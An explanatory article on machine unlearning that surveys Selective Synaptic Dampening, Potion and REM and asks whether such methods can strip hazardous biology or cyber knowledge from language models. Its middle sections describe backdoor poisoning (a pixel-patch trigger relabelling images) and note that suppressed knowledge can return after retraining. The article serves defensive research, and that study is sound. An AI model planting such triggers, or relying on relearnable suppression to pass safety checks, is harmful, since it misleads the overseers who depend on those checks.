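# Alexandra Brintrup's Work on Machine Unlearning and the Removal of Capabilities from AI Models

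## How Selective Synaptic Dampening makes a model forget data

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove something it learned, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the deletion of their data, but deleting a photograph from a company's database does not change a model already trained on it. The same problem arises with copyright claims and mislabelled training examples. AI safety researchers have since taken an interest in unlearning because they hope to remove knowledge from general-purpose AI models that would help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

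Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) introduced Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), an unlearning method, in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* and tested it on image classifiers. SSD finds the weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, that matter far more to the unwanted images than to the training data as a whole. It then shrinks those weights towards zero by multiplying them by factors below one, a technique called parameter dampening. SSD needs no further training afterwards. Its arithmetic doesn't require the data to be images, so one can ask whether it would also remove a hazardous capability from a large model.

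Alexandra Brintrup is Professor in Digital Manufacturing at the University of Cambridge, where she leads the Supply Chain Artificial Intelligence Lab. According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Professor Alexandra Brintrup* page, she trained as a manufacturing systems engineer, completed a PhD in AI that included work on genetic algorithms, and now studies prediction, optimisation and emergent patterns in supply chains. Jack Foster and Stefan Schoepf share first authorship of the Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) paper. Both worked in Brintrup's lab as doctoral students, according to C2D3's *Jack Foster* page and Schoepf's Institute for Manufacturing profile.

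### What counts as forgetting

In an unlearning experiment, the researcher first divides the training data into two sets. The forget set contains the examples whose effect they want to remove, and the retain set contains the rest, on which the model should perform as before.

Unlearning has worked to the extent that the treated model behaves like one retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. The retrained model can still get some of the forget set right, since it may recognise those images from what it learned elsewhere. Foster and colleagues reject zero accuracy on the forget set as a goal, following earlier work by Chundawat and colleagues, who gave the example of a model that labels a Boeing airliner a mushroom. A model that can classify other aircraft would not normally make that mistake, so an attacker can infer that someone has tampered with how it classifies that aircraft. Unlearning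 researchers call this the Streisand effect.

Accuracy alone does not show whether traces of the data remain, so Foster and colleagues also run a membership inference attack, which tries to work out whether a particular example was in the training set. The attack relies on the fact that models usually perform better on their training data than on new data. In the version used for SSD, a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) sorts images into seen and unseen using the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible labels. The score is the percentage of the forget set classified as seen. As with accuracy, the target is the retrained model's score, which is often above zero.

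### The procedure

SSD rests on a measure of how much each weight matters to a given set of examples. For any example, the network assigns some probability to the correct label. The gradient of the logarithm of that probability with respect to one weight is the rate at which it would change if someone nudged the weight. Fisher importance squares this gradient, so that increases and decreases count alike, and averages it over the examples:

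F(w) = average over the examples of (∂ log p(correct label) / ∂w)²

If a weight's importance is near zero, a small change to it will hardly alter the predictions for those examples. These importance values are the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which also has entries for pairs of weights. SSD uses only the diagonal, so it scores each weight separately. Near the end of training, the diagonal approximates the curvature of the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and takes less computation than calculating that curvature directly.

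Each weight gets two scores, F_all over the whole training set and F_forget over the forget set. Foster and colleagues build up to their rule from a cruder one. Setting every weight with a non-zero F_forget to zero would certainly produce forgetting, but most weights matter at least slightly to the forget set, so it would also wreck the model. Zeroing only the weights whose importance to the forget set is many times their importance to the other data is safer. The trouble then is that a weight barely over the threshold gets the same treatment as one far beyond it. In the final version, therefore, the shrinkage depends on the ratio of the two scores:

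1. After training, compute F_all for every weight and store it. The training data can then go.
2. When a request to forget arrives, compute F_forget for every weight.
3. Select each weight for which F_forget > α · F_all.
4. Multiply each selected weight by β = min(λ · F_all / F_forget, 1), and leave all the others alone.

The user chooses α and λ. Raising α selects fewer weights, and lowering λ shrinks the selected weights more. The "min" stops a large λ from making a weight grow. As a shortcut, step 1 uses the whole training set instead of the retain set. This avoids a new calculation over the retain set for every request, and the two sets are nearly identical when the forget set is small.

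The paper uses α = 10 and λ = 1 for ResNet18, the smaller of its two networks, on its standard image-classification tasks. Suppose a weight of 0.50 has F_all = 0.02 and F_forget = 0.30. The ratio is 15, which is above 10, so SSD multiplies the weight by β = 0.02 / 0.30, or about 0.067, reducing it to about 0.033. Another weight with the same F_all but an F_forget of 0.16 has a ratio of 8, so SSD leaves it unchanged.

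Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) is less gradual than Foster and colleagues' description suggests. They describe a method that removes the most specialised weights almost completely, protects the general ones and dampens those in between in proportion. But SSD selects a weight only if F_forget > α · F_all, and it multiplies each selected weight by β = λ · F_all / F_forget, so β is always below λ/α. With α = 10 and λ = 1, every selected weight loses more than 90% of its size, while one just under the threshold loses nothing. For face recognition, Foster and colleagues set α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which puts β below 0.002 and almost deletes every selected weight.

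The formula also limits how much SSD can forget at once. F_all is an average over all the training examples, including the forget set. If the forget set makes up a fraction p of the data, then F_all is at least p · F_forget, so F_forget / F_all cannot exceed 1/p. At α = 10, with importance averaged example by example as above, SSD selects nothing once the forget set reaches a tenth of the data. Lowering α allows larger forget sets but weakens protection for everything else. Foster and colleagues do not give this derivation, but they name large forget sets as an open problem and note that experiments typically forget no more than 5–10% of the data.

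### Results on image classes

The main experiments use CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They test two networks, a ResNet18 with 11 million weights and a Vision Transformer with 85 million. In the experiment below, the forget set is every training picture of a rocket.

| Network | Measure | Original model | Retrained model | After SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Accuracy on rockets | 80.9% | 0% | 0% |
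| ResNet18 | Accuracy on the retain set | 76.3% | 72.8% | 74.5% |
| ResNet18 | Membership inference | 93.4% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| ResNet18 | Run time | 111 s | 1,805 s | 120 s |
| Vision Transformer | Accuracy on rockets | 94.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision Transformer | Accuracy on the retain set | 88.9% | 90.1% | 88.9% |
| Vision Transformer | Membership inference | 94.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Vision Transformer | Run time | 470 s | 1,940 s | 656 s |

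On both networks, SSD's results are close to the retrained model's, while changing only 1.7% of the weights. The run times include loading the model and measuring the result, so even the unmodified original has one. Without that overhead, SSD takes roughly 9 seconds on ResNet18, compared with 28 minutes for retraining. On the Vision Transformer, SSD takes about 3 minutes and retraining about 24. These differences are approximate because the timings varied between runs, but SSD's advantage is large regardless. SSD spends most of its time computing F_all, which anyone expecting repeated requests can compute once in advance.

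Comparing SSD with Fisher Forgetting, a 2020 method by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, shows how much the selection step matters. Both methods use Fisher importance, but Fisher Forgetting adds noise across the whole network, while SSD edits a small part of it. On the ResNet18 rocket task, Fisher Forgetting took about eight hours and left the model with 1.2% accuracy on the retain set, about what guessing would achieve.

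SSD worked less well on other classes. After SSD, the Vision Transformer still recognised 37% of the lamps it was supposed to forget, while a retrained model recognised none. But the membership score fell to 0.4%, so anyone relying on the attack alone would have counted this as a success.

SSD can also make a model forget too much. Foster and colleagues ran a version of the task in which the labels were 20 broad categories, each made up of five of the original classes, and the forget set was one of those classes. A ResNet18 retrained without any pictures of babies still put 80% of them in the right broad category, presumably because it had many pictures of other people to learn from. After SSD, the figure was 9%. On the Vision Transformer, SSD nearly matched retraining, at 94% against 93%. It is hard to predict which outcome a new forget set will produce.

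Foster and colleagues tried SSD on whole classes, subclasses and randomly chosen images. The same three researchers later adapted it to maliciously altered training data in *Potion* (2024).

### Limits the authors state

Foster and colleagues acknowledge that SSD gives no mathematical guarantee that the model has forgotten a given example, and say the same is true of every method they compared it with.

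Choosing α and λ is a practical problem. The authors searched for good values on only two classes, then reused them with some adjustment between networks and tasks. This worked for most CIFAR-100 classes. But when they made ResNet18 forget the class "baby", α = 10 reduced accuracy on the retain set from 76% to 44%. Raising α to 20 restored it to 73%, and the class was still forgotten. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) replaced Fisher importance with the sensitivity of the model's output, which requires no labels. In its trials on the rocket class, a fairly wide range of α values was safe, but α = 1 was too low and cut retain accuracy to 17%, while α = 50 was too high and left the model recognising 72% of the rockets.

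The last limit is that damage can build up with repeated use. Many unlearning methods end by training on the retain set to repair accidental damage, but SSD has no such step. After enough unlearning requests, the model's performance on the retained data starts to decline, and badly chosen settings make this happen sooner.

### From forgetting data to removing capabilities

Foster and colleagues mention harmful information once, in the abstract, where they say unlearning is becoming important for privacy law "as well as to remove harmful, manipulated, or outdated information". They do not define "harmful", and they ran no experiments on dangerous material. Their forget sets were things like rockets, mushrooms and celebrities' faces. In the body of the paper, they argue in terms of privacy, saying that a model may still recognize that a picture contains a person, as long as it can no longer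 identify that person as Jane Smith.

Brintrup's later work on unlearning has addressed similar problems. She co-wrote *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty et al., 2024), which deals with private and copyrighted information, and *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer et al., 2025), which deals with corrupted training data in image classifiers. She has also written about the risks of AI in manufacturing firms, in *Trustworthy, responsible and ethical artificial intelligence in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and Tiwari, 2025). She appears to have made no public statement about removing dangerous capabilities from AI models.

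Other people would therefore have to make the case for using SSD in that way, and it would have to meet a higher standard. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that, ideally, the model should be unable to show the unwanted behaviour even when someone tries to extract the knowledge, when the situation is unfamiliar (a foreign language, for instance), or after a small amount of further training. An argument that SSD or a similar method can go from forgetting rockets to meeting this standard needs three premises, all of which must be true.

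1. Examples can specify what to remove. SSD gets its instructions entirely from the forget set. In the rocket experiment that set held every training picture of a rocket. Nobody could collect every text that contributed to a language model's grasp of virology, so a forget set for virology would only be a sample of it.

2. The capability sits in weights that one can tell apart from the rest. Foster and colleagues begin from the intuition that some weights matter to the forget set and not to the retain set, and they support it with evidence that networks memorise particular training examples. A broad skill may be different. If dangerous biology and ordinary biology depend on the same weights, SSD will either leave those weights alone or damage both.

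3. Shrinking those weights erases the capability and does not merely hide it. Accuracy and membership inference both measure a model's outputs as it stands after treatment. A model could do well on both and still hold the knowledge in a form that a little more training would bring back.

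## Forgetting examples and removing a capability are different goals

The first premise is that examples can specify what to remove. Suppose a developer gives an unlearning method a forget set of a hundred virology papers. The developer might want the model to behave as if it had never read those papers, or as if it had never read any virology. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers use "unlearning" for both requests, which leads them to expect a method built for one to work for the other.

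### Two reference models

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish the two goals by the model a perfect method would produce. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and S_full all examples in D that show the behaviour in question. S may be only a small part of S_full.

- Data forgetting aims at a model trained from scratch on D without S.
- Capability removal aims at a model trained from scratch on D without S_full.

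They call data forgetting "untraining" because it reverses training, which fits a model to a finite list of examples. They keep "unlearning" for capability removal because learning means doing well on examples outside the list, and the removal has to extend to such examples too. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) draw a similar line in *Position*, but want to reserve "machine unlearning" for data forgetting and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment.

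How far apart the two goals are depends on how much the model relied on the particular examples in S. A score devised by Vitaly Feldman measures this for a single example x:

memorisation(x) = P(model gets x right, trained with x) − P(model gets x right, trained without x)

The probabilities are over repeated training runs. A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because no model would give that answer without having been trained on that picture. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero, because the model can learn to recognise it from the other cat pictures. If S contains a few ordinary cat pictures, a perfect data-forgetting method should leave the model almost unchanged. Capability removal with the same S requires a large change, after which the model recognises cats no better than one trained without any pictures of cats.

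Foster and colleagues tested SSD on something close to the ordinary-cat case. They made a ResNet18 forget 100 randomly chosen pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The original model labelled 95.3% of the 100 correctly, a model retrained without them 94.1%, and the SSD-treated model 93.6%. The membership inference attack classified 75.8% of them as training data in the original model, 74.2% in the retrained one and 72.7% after SSD. The data count as forgotten because the SSD-treated model performs much like the retrained one, but it can still recognise what the pictures show.

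The test is weak evidence for SSD, though. A method that did nothing would have passed, because the original model was already within two points of the retrained one on both measures. SSD's accuracy on the 100 forgotten pictures also varied by about five points between runs. The test is better at detecting methods that do too much. One such method, Amnesiac, trains the model on the forgotten pictures with random wrong labels, which cut accuracy on them to 59%.

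The two goals coincide when S contains every example of the behaviour. This was true of all SSD's experiments on whole classes, so SSD never had to generalise from some rockets to the others. Forgetting data can also remove a capability when S was its main source. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another firm's model. If that material made the company's model good at mathematics, forgetting it properly means getting worse at mathematics, even on problems that don't appear in the material.

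Membership inference is a suitable test only for data forgetting. Suppose the training set contains ten thousand virology papers, including the hundred to be forgotten. After unlearning, the attack may find no sign that the model was trained on those hundred. The model can still retain virology knowledge from the other 9,900, and the same attack might well identify those as training data. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore call the attack inappropriate for judging whether a dangerous behaviour has been removed.

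One objection is that the field already drew this distinction with the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that those terms don't make clear whether they describe a method's input or its output. Someone who wants to remove a concept also has to supply data, and the result might be no change, removal of the influence of those examples alone, or removal of the whole concept. It is unclear which term applies to the last outcome. Defining each goal by a reference model settles this. The reply seems right about definitions, but it helps less in practice, since nobody can train the second reference model without first listing S_full.

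They also concede that when S is only part of S_full, it does not pick out one behaviour. A hundred virology papers, for example, are also examples of biology, of scientific English and of documents with reference lists. SSD compares the forget set with the training data as a whole, so it partly protects anything common in the rest of the data. What it removes may or may not be the behaviour the developer had in mind.

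For some capabilities, S_full may not exist at all. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection in images. A model may learn it from many different kinds of picture, with no natural subset to leave out, and they exclude such general capabilities from their definition. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues say that WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, does not correspond to any well-defined part of the training data. Someone also has to decide what counts as "harmful", since a rule against help with bombs could cover only step-by-step instructions or include a lot of ordinary chemistry.

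### Poisoned data as a middle case

Poisoned training data allow a controlled test of whether unlearning generalises from a sample. The experimenter plants the bad examples and so knows the full set, S_full, exactly, but gives the unlearning method only some of them. This partial discovery is normal for a developer who finds tampered data in a large collection scraped from the web.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compared SSD with retraining and several other methods when only some of the bad data has been identified. For their poisoning test, they put a small patch of white pixels in the bottom-right corner of 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and relabelled those pictures as the first class. A model trained on these data learns to give that label to any picture with the patch, called a trigger. They then ran each method with between 10%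 and 100% of the poisoned pictures identified.

Retraining without the pictures the developer had found did not help until those made up at least 80% of the total. The model learned the trigger again from even a hundred or so left in the data. SSD removed the trigger with only 50 of the pictures (10%) found. It also worked with small samples on a set of medical scans.

SSD has an advantage partly because it does no training on the retain set, so the poisoned pictures still hidden there cannot reinstate the trigger. These pictures do count towards F_all, the importance of each weight to the whole training set, and so they protect the trigger a little. At 1% of the data, their effect on the average is small.

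SSD succeeded but lowered accuracy on unaffected pictures by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, averaged over the different discovery rates, while the other methods left it about the same or slightly better. SSD failed completely on a second kind of corruption, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. After SSD, the model mixed up the two animals as much as before.

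Their explanation is that a trigger depends on a few weights while the confusion is spread over many. They checked this by plotting the ratio of F_forget to F_all for every weight. A few weights had ratios as high as about 800 with the trigger, while no weight reached 200 with the swapped labels. This fits the explanation, though they compared only two cases.

### Potion

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup designed *Potion* for the trigger problem. It keeps SSD's rule for shrinking weights and changes two things around it.

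The first change is to the importance score. SSD divides by F_all, so if a noisy estimate puts F_all too close to zero, the ratio becomes huge and SSD shrinks a weight the model needs. The loss-free version of SSD scores a weight by how strongly the squared length of the model's output vector responds to it. Squaring spreads the scores out and produces more values near zero, so Potion uses the length itself, which makes these mistakes rarer.

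The second change is a way to choose α, the selection threshold. Under partial discovery, a developer has no clean data to tune it on. Accuracy on the retain set falls even when the treatment works, because the hidden poisoned pictures stop matching their false labels. Potion therefore measures accuracy only on the discovered poison. It lowers α in small steps, selecting more weights each time, and stops once the model's accuracy on the false labels drops below a fifth of its starting value. The threshold is above zero because, with ten classes, about a tenth of the poisoned pictures really belong to the class the attacker chose, and the only way to make the model get those wrong is to damage it.

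*Potion* reports the share of poison "healed", which is how often the model correctly labels pictures containing the trigger, as a percentage of the rate for a model trained without poison. Potion healed 93.7% on average across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 0.2% to 2% of the data poisoned and 10% to 100% of the poisoned data discovered. SSD healed 83.4% and retraining 40.7%, compared with 18.2% for no treatment. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by an average of 1.4 points with Potion and 5.7 with SSD, and did not fall with retraining. Given only one poisoned picture, Potion still healed 68%, while SSD had no effect.

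Other triggers were harder to remove. On a Vision Transformer trained on a ten-class set of larger photographs, Potion healed 97% of the poison when the trigger was a patch, and about as much when the patch moved between corners. When the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, Potion healed 81%, and SSD with the same search for α healed 29%. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup suggest that a trigger is easier to remove when it is a separate part of the image than when it is mixed in with the rest. They did not test swapped labels because, they argue, such examples have no common link for a method to remove.

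### Redirection for Erasing Memory

A developer who finds corrupted data may not know which kind it is. In their paper on REM (Redirection for Erasing Memory), Schoepf and colleagues classify the possibilities by discovery rate, which is the share of the corrupted examples that the developer has found, and by regularity, which is how much the corrupted examples have in common. Regularity is low for random wrong labels, medium for swaps between two classes, and high for examples that share a trigger.

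Each earlier method works in one part of this space and fails in others. Retraining works despite hidden random errors, because each one affects little beyond itself, but a few hidden examples of a trigger bring the whole pattern back. Potion fails on random errors because it assumes that the corruption sits in a small set of places in the network. That is plausible for a trigger, but a thousand unrelated mistakes are unlikely to share a location, and Potion keeps shrinking weights in search of one until it ruins the model.

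REM does not rely on the corruption already being in one place. It tries to move it into one, in four steps:

1. Add new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network.
2. Train the original part of the network away from the forget set's labels, using only the forget set, until its accuracy on them falls below 20%. This also does some damage to its general accuracy.
3. Repair the damage by training on all the data, including the hidden corrupted examples. Every example passes through the whole original network and through its own random selection of the new neurons, except that all the forget-set examples share one selection. Meanwhile, keep pushing the forget set's labels out of the original part.
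4. Delete the new neurons.

The shared selection is meant to make wrong labels easier to learn through the new neurons than through the original ones, and the last step discards the new neurons. In a trial where the poisoned pictures contained a trigger and half of them had been identified, the original part of the network at first gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned pictures. After five rounds of training, it did so for about 10%, which is chance level, while the network with the new neurons attached still responded to the trigger.

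The main comparison used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted pictures and a ResNet-9 at half its usual capacity. The figures below are averages over the three levels of regularity and ten discovery rates. "Healed" is the share of corrupted training pictures that the model labels correctly, and the combined score is the product of the two accuracies, calculated for each run and then averaged.

| Method | Healed | Accuracy on clean pictures | Combined score |
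|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2 |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 |
| Step 2 of REM alone | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4 |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 |

Potion's average is low because it did poorly on the less regular corruptions, which it was not built for. REM also scored highest with a Vision Transformer trained on photographs of house numbers. With a full-capacity ResNet-9, which can memorise more wrong labels, REM's score dropped to 59.7 but was still the highest of the methods tested.

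### From a trigger to hazardous knowledge

These experiments support a limited form of the first premise. A sample, sometimes a very small one, can specify a behaviour if its examples consistently share something that the rest of the data lack. Hazardous knowledge partly meets that condition, because texts on growing dangerous viruses share a subject and a vocabulary. They are therefore much closer to the regular end of the scale than to random errors. Schoepf and colleagues remark that, informally, a highly regular corruption is no different from any other concept a model learns, such as a stop sign.

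The sample may not even have to come from the training data. This matters for language models because researchers often cannot inspect the training data, and Triantafillou and colleagues note that the forget sets they use may not have been in those data. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) propose a method for when the original data are gone. They briefly train the model on a few substitute examples of the same kind of corruption to strengthen the fault, then subtract a multiple of the resulting change from the original weights. SSD could also use substitutes, since its formula doesn't require the forget set to be part of the training set, but it would still need F_all or a stand-in for it.

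A capability also differs from a trigger in how it is spread across the data. Every poisoned picture contains the entire trigger, which is why one picture can be enough. No virology paper covers all of virology, so a sample of papers leaves out much of what the developer wants to remove, and the method would have to generalize to material it hasn't seen. None of the poisoning experiments tests that. The closest case is the wave pattern, which was blended into the rest of the picture. SSD did badly on it, and Potion did worse than usual.

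A trigger also has no legitimate use. Once it is removed, the model relies on the features of cats and ships it has already learned, and its answers improve. Knowledge of how viruses spread between cells, however, is useful to vaccine researchers as well as to attackers. In *Potion*'s CIFAR experiments, the poison also made up at most 2% of the data, so the undiscovered part barely raised F_all. If a large share of a model's training text draws on the same biology, F_all will be higher for the weights involved, and SSD will select fewer of them.

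In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) expect unlearning to become harder as its target becomes less tied to particular examples. They regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data. Knowledge spread over many documents is harder to trace, and a capability that arises when a model combines several basic skills may not be traceable to any particular documents. A model might lose a specific route for making a chemical and then work it out again from ordinary chemistry that the developer chose to keep.

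If they are right, even perfect capability removal might not be enough for safety. It aims to match a model trained without S_full, and that model may still be able to do some of what the developer fears. In a small-scale example, the network retrained without any pictures of babies still put most babies in the right broad category. A developer worried about weapons might want the model to know less than this reference model does, and Yoon and colleagues treat any such demand as a question of policy, which can't be settled from the training data.

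## Whether a capability sits in weights that can be singled out

SSD can remove hazardous knowledge only if it sits in weights that matter much more to the forget set than to other data. Researchers call the search for such weights localisation. Two groups have tried SSD on hazardous knowledge in a language model, and both got poor results.

### SSD on Zephyr-7B

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran the earlier trial, described in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so experts wrote questions on neighbouring topics, such as research that comes before the dangerous step. To check whether these were a good substitute, Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biology questions they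 had withheld as too sensitive. The models scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

The task was to remove a capability using a sample of text, called the forget set. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers that the experts had used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, it consisted of passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The questions themselves were not used in the unlearning. Success meant a WMDP score near 25%, the score expected from guessing, with little change on MMLU, a general exam that covers subjects from law to college biology.

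A language model gives a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, whereas an image classifier gives one probability to the correct label. Li and colleagues therefore computed importance from the gradient of log-perplexity, which is the average of −log p(next token) over a text. They compared the forget set with a separate retain set, whereas the original SSD uses the whole training set. They tried all 36 combinations of six selection thresholds from 0.1 to 5 and six dampening constants from 0.00001 to 1.

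The WMDP paper tests SSD and its own method on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The paper's figures differ between versions, and those below come from the version with 4,157 questions, which calls its method CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). Later studies use RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method by the same authors, for comparison. The last two columns give the share of the above-chance score that each method removed. For biology under SSD, this is (65.5 − 55.2) / (65.5 − 25), or about a quarter.

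| Test | Original | After SSD | After CUT | Lost to SSD | Lost to CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 55.2% | 29.3% | 25% | 89% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 50% | all |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 44.2% | 35.9% | 40.5% | 43% | 19% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 41.5% | 57.0% | 51% | 4% |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3% | 48.6% | 64.6% | 41% | 2% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 40.4% | 22.9% | 44% | all |

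SSD removed a quarter of the model's hazardous biology knowledge, but it also removed half of the general knowledge. Chemistry knowledge fell more than biology knowledge did, even though chemistry was not in the forget set. This looks like damage to the model as a whole, with no sign that SSD had located the biology knowledge.

CUT trains a few neighbouring layers, without searching for special weights, until hazardous text produces different activations (the numbers that pass between layers), while keeping the activations for Wikipedia text close to what they were. Its scores show that it suppressed the hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B without wrecking the model. It may not have erased that knowledge, since further training on cybersecurity text restored the cybersecurity score in a related model.

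### SSD on Gemma

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) tried SSD on gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion weights. They scored the model only on questions it had answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options before unlearning, so its score started at 100%. For each unlearning method, they picked the settings that lowered the WMDP score most while keeping at least 99% of the model's accuracy on MMLU questions chosen in the same way.

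Under that rule, SSD barely lowered Gemma's hazardous scores. The model still scored 99.44% on biology and 98.91% on cybersecurity, or three wrong answers out of 522 and three out of 275. RMU lowered the scores to 50% and 88%. SSD had lowered Zephyr's hazardous scores, but only with heavy damage to everything else, which the rules for Gemma forbade.

The best-performing settings hint at why. For biology, Muhamed and colleagues report a threshold of 0.5 and a dampening constant of 0.001. SSD has only two main settings, so these must be α and λ, respectively. For rockets and other CIFAR-100 classes, Foster and colleagues had used α = 10 on their smaller network. At α = 0.5, SSD selects any weight that matters more than half as much to the hazardous papers as to ordinary text, including weights that matter more to ordinary text. With λ = 0.001, it then shrinks each selected weight by at least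 99.8%.

Muhamed and colleagues draw no conclusion from this, but it suggests that few weights were specific to hazardous biology. In the poisoned image classifiers, the most specialised weights had importance ratios of around 800. Li and colleagues tried values by hand and settled on a range that stops at 5, which also suggests that higher thresholds achieved little. One likely reason is that most words in a virology paper are ordinary English. SSD averages importance over all of them, so the weights that handle grammar score highly on both sets of text.

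This inference is weak, however. A ratio of one means "equally important" only if the two sets of text produce gradients of similar overall size, and they may not. The best setting, 0.5, also beat the others by a handful of questions at most, so its lead could be due to chance.

Muhamed and colleagues' own method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, applies a similar ratio to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than to weights. An SAE is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, each active on only a few inputs. The method picks features that are much more active on hazardous text than on Wikipedia, and sets them to a large negative value when enough words in a prompt activate them. This cut the biology score to 29.64% and the cybersecurity score to 26.74%, with MMLU accuracy above 99%.

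So the model's representation of hazardous biology was distinct from the rest, at least enough to recognise prompts about it. Looking for it one weight at a time may be the problem. Muhamed and colleagues note that networks store several features along the same dimensions, a property called superposition, and a weight that serves many features will not look specific to any of them. But their method is a guardrail that runs alongside the model and does not change the weights, so the knowledge stays in them.

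### Was SSD given a fair trial?

A defender of SSD could object that both groups used it only as a baseline for their own methods. They changed little besides the loss and searched the same 36 combinations of settings. Neither tried the improved importance score from Potion. The models are also small and old by current standards. Li and colleagues ran an experiment on a 34-billion-weight model, but left SSD out because it had done badly on Zephyr.

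This is a good reason not to treat the exact scores as SSD's limit, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the whole gap. Shashwat Goel and Ponnurangam Kumaraguru worked on both WMDP and the study in which SSD removed triggers from image classifiers, so the team knew the method and had seen it succeed. Better tuning would also have to make SSD remove hazardous biology faster than general knowledge, the reverse of what it did in these trials. A larger model might have more specialised weights, but these trials don't show whether it would.

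### Looking for the right weights

If SSD is just a poor way of finding the weights that hold a capability, a better method could still find them. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments to test the assumption that identifying and changing particular weights is an effective way to remove knowledge from a language model. They concluded that the assumption does not hold.

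Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, are more optimistic about localisation, provided it is done with the right method. One method finds the parts of a model that most affect its answer. Another finds the layers where the model retrieves a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, before later layers turn that fact into an answer. Guo and colleagues expected changes at the retrieval stage to last better, because disrupting only the later stage leaves the fact inside the model, and an attacker may find another way to get it out. They found that robustness differed starkly depending on how they had located the parts to change. SSD's importance score measures how strongly a weight affects the output, so SSD seems closer to the first method, which they distrust.

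These searches are hard to judge because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Checking one localisation method against another shows only whether the two agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They continued training two open language models, with one and seven billion weights, on general text mixed with text about 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, while general text could change any of them. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set.

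After running an unlearning method, they scored each weight by how it had changed. They measured localisation as the probability that a random weight from the forget set's region scores higher than one from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one gets 1.

SimNPO, the best of three existing methods, scored 0.515 when used to make the smaller model forget email addresses. Judged by the model's answers alone, it produced nearly as much forgetting as the best method in the comparison, but it suppressed the addresses mostly by changing weights that did not store them. Boglioni and colleagues did not test SSD. The most similar method they tested, MemFlex, uses gradients to find parts of the model where the forget and retain sets diverge, and it localised no better than SimNPO.

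Boglioni and colleagues also gave the correct weights to a simple method that raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. This version, OracleGrad, scored 0.915, but a high score was expected because it could edit only the correct weights. Its effects on the model are more informative. It forgot the email addresses, kept the retained ones and did only moderate harm to the model's general ability. When the treated models were trained further on other personal data, OracleGrad leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licences, it was no more resistant than SimNPO.

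Knowing where a capability is stored therefore helps a great deal, if it has a specific location. LACUNA can't show that hazardous knowledge has one, because it forced isolated facts about individuals into particular weights. A model learns virology from many sources throughout its training, alongside everything else it learns. Boglioni and colleagues accept that an ordinary model's memories may not be very localised.

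### Entangled knowledge

Even a perfect search would fail if the hazardous and the harmless knowledge used the same weights. Researchers call two subjects entangled when they share structure inside a network. Li and colleagues' results show signs of this. CUT barely affected scores on college biology but reduced those on introductory virology to chance level. In a separate test, removing law from Zephyr also cut its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4%, whereas removing physics left its mathematics score almost unchanged. These side effects might come from an imprecise method, though, rather than from how the model stores the subjects.

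To separate the two explanations, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, 2026) varied the model and kept the data and unlearning methods fixed. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. The models differed in how much of their training used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), from none to all of it. SGTM lets biology articles change only a small reserved group of weights. The more of its training used SGTM, the further apart a model's activations for biology and other subjects were.

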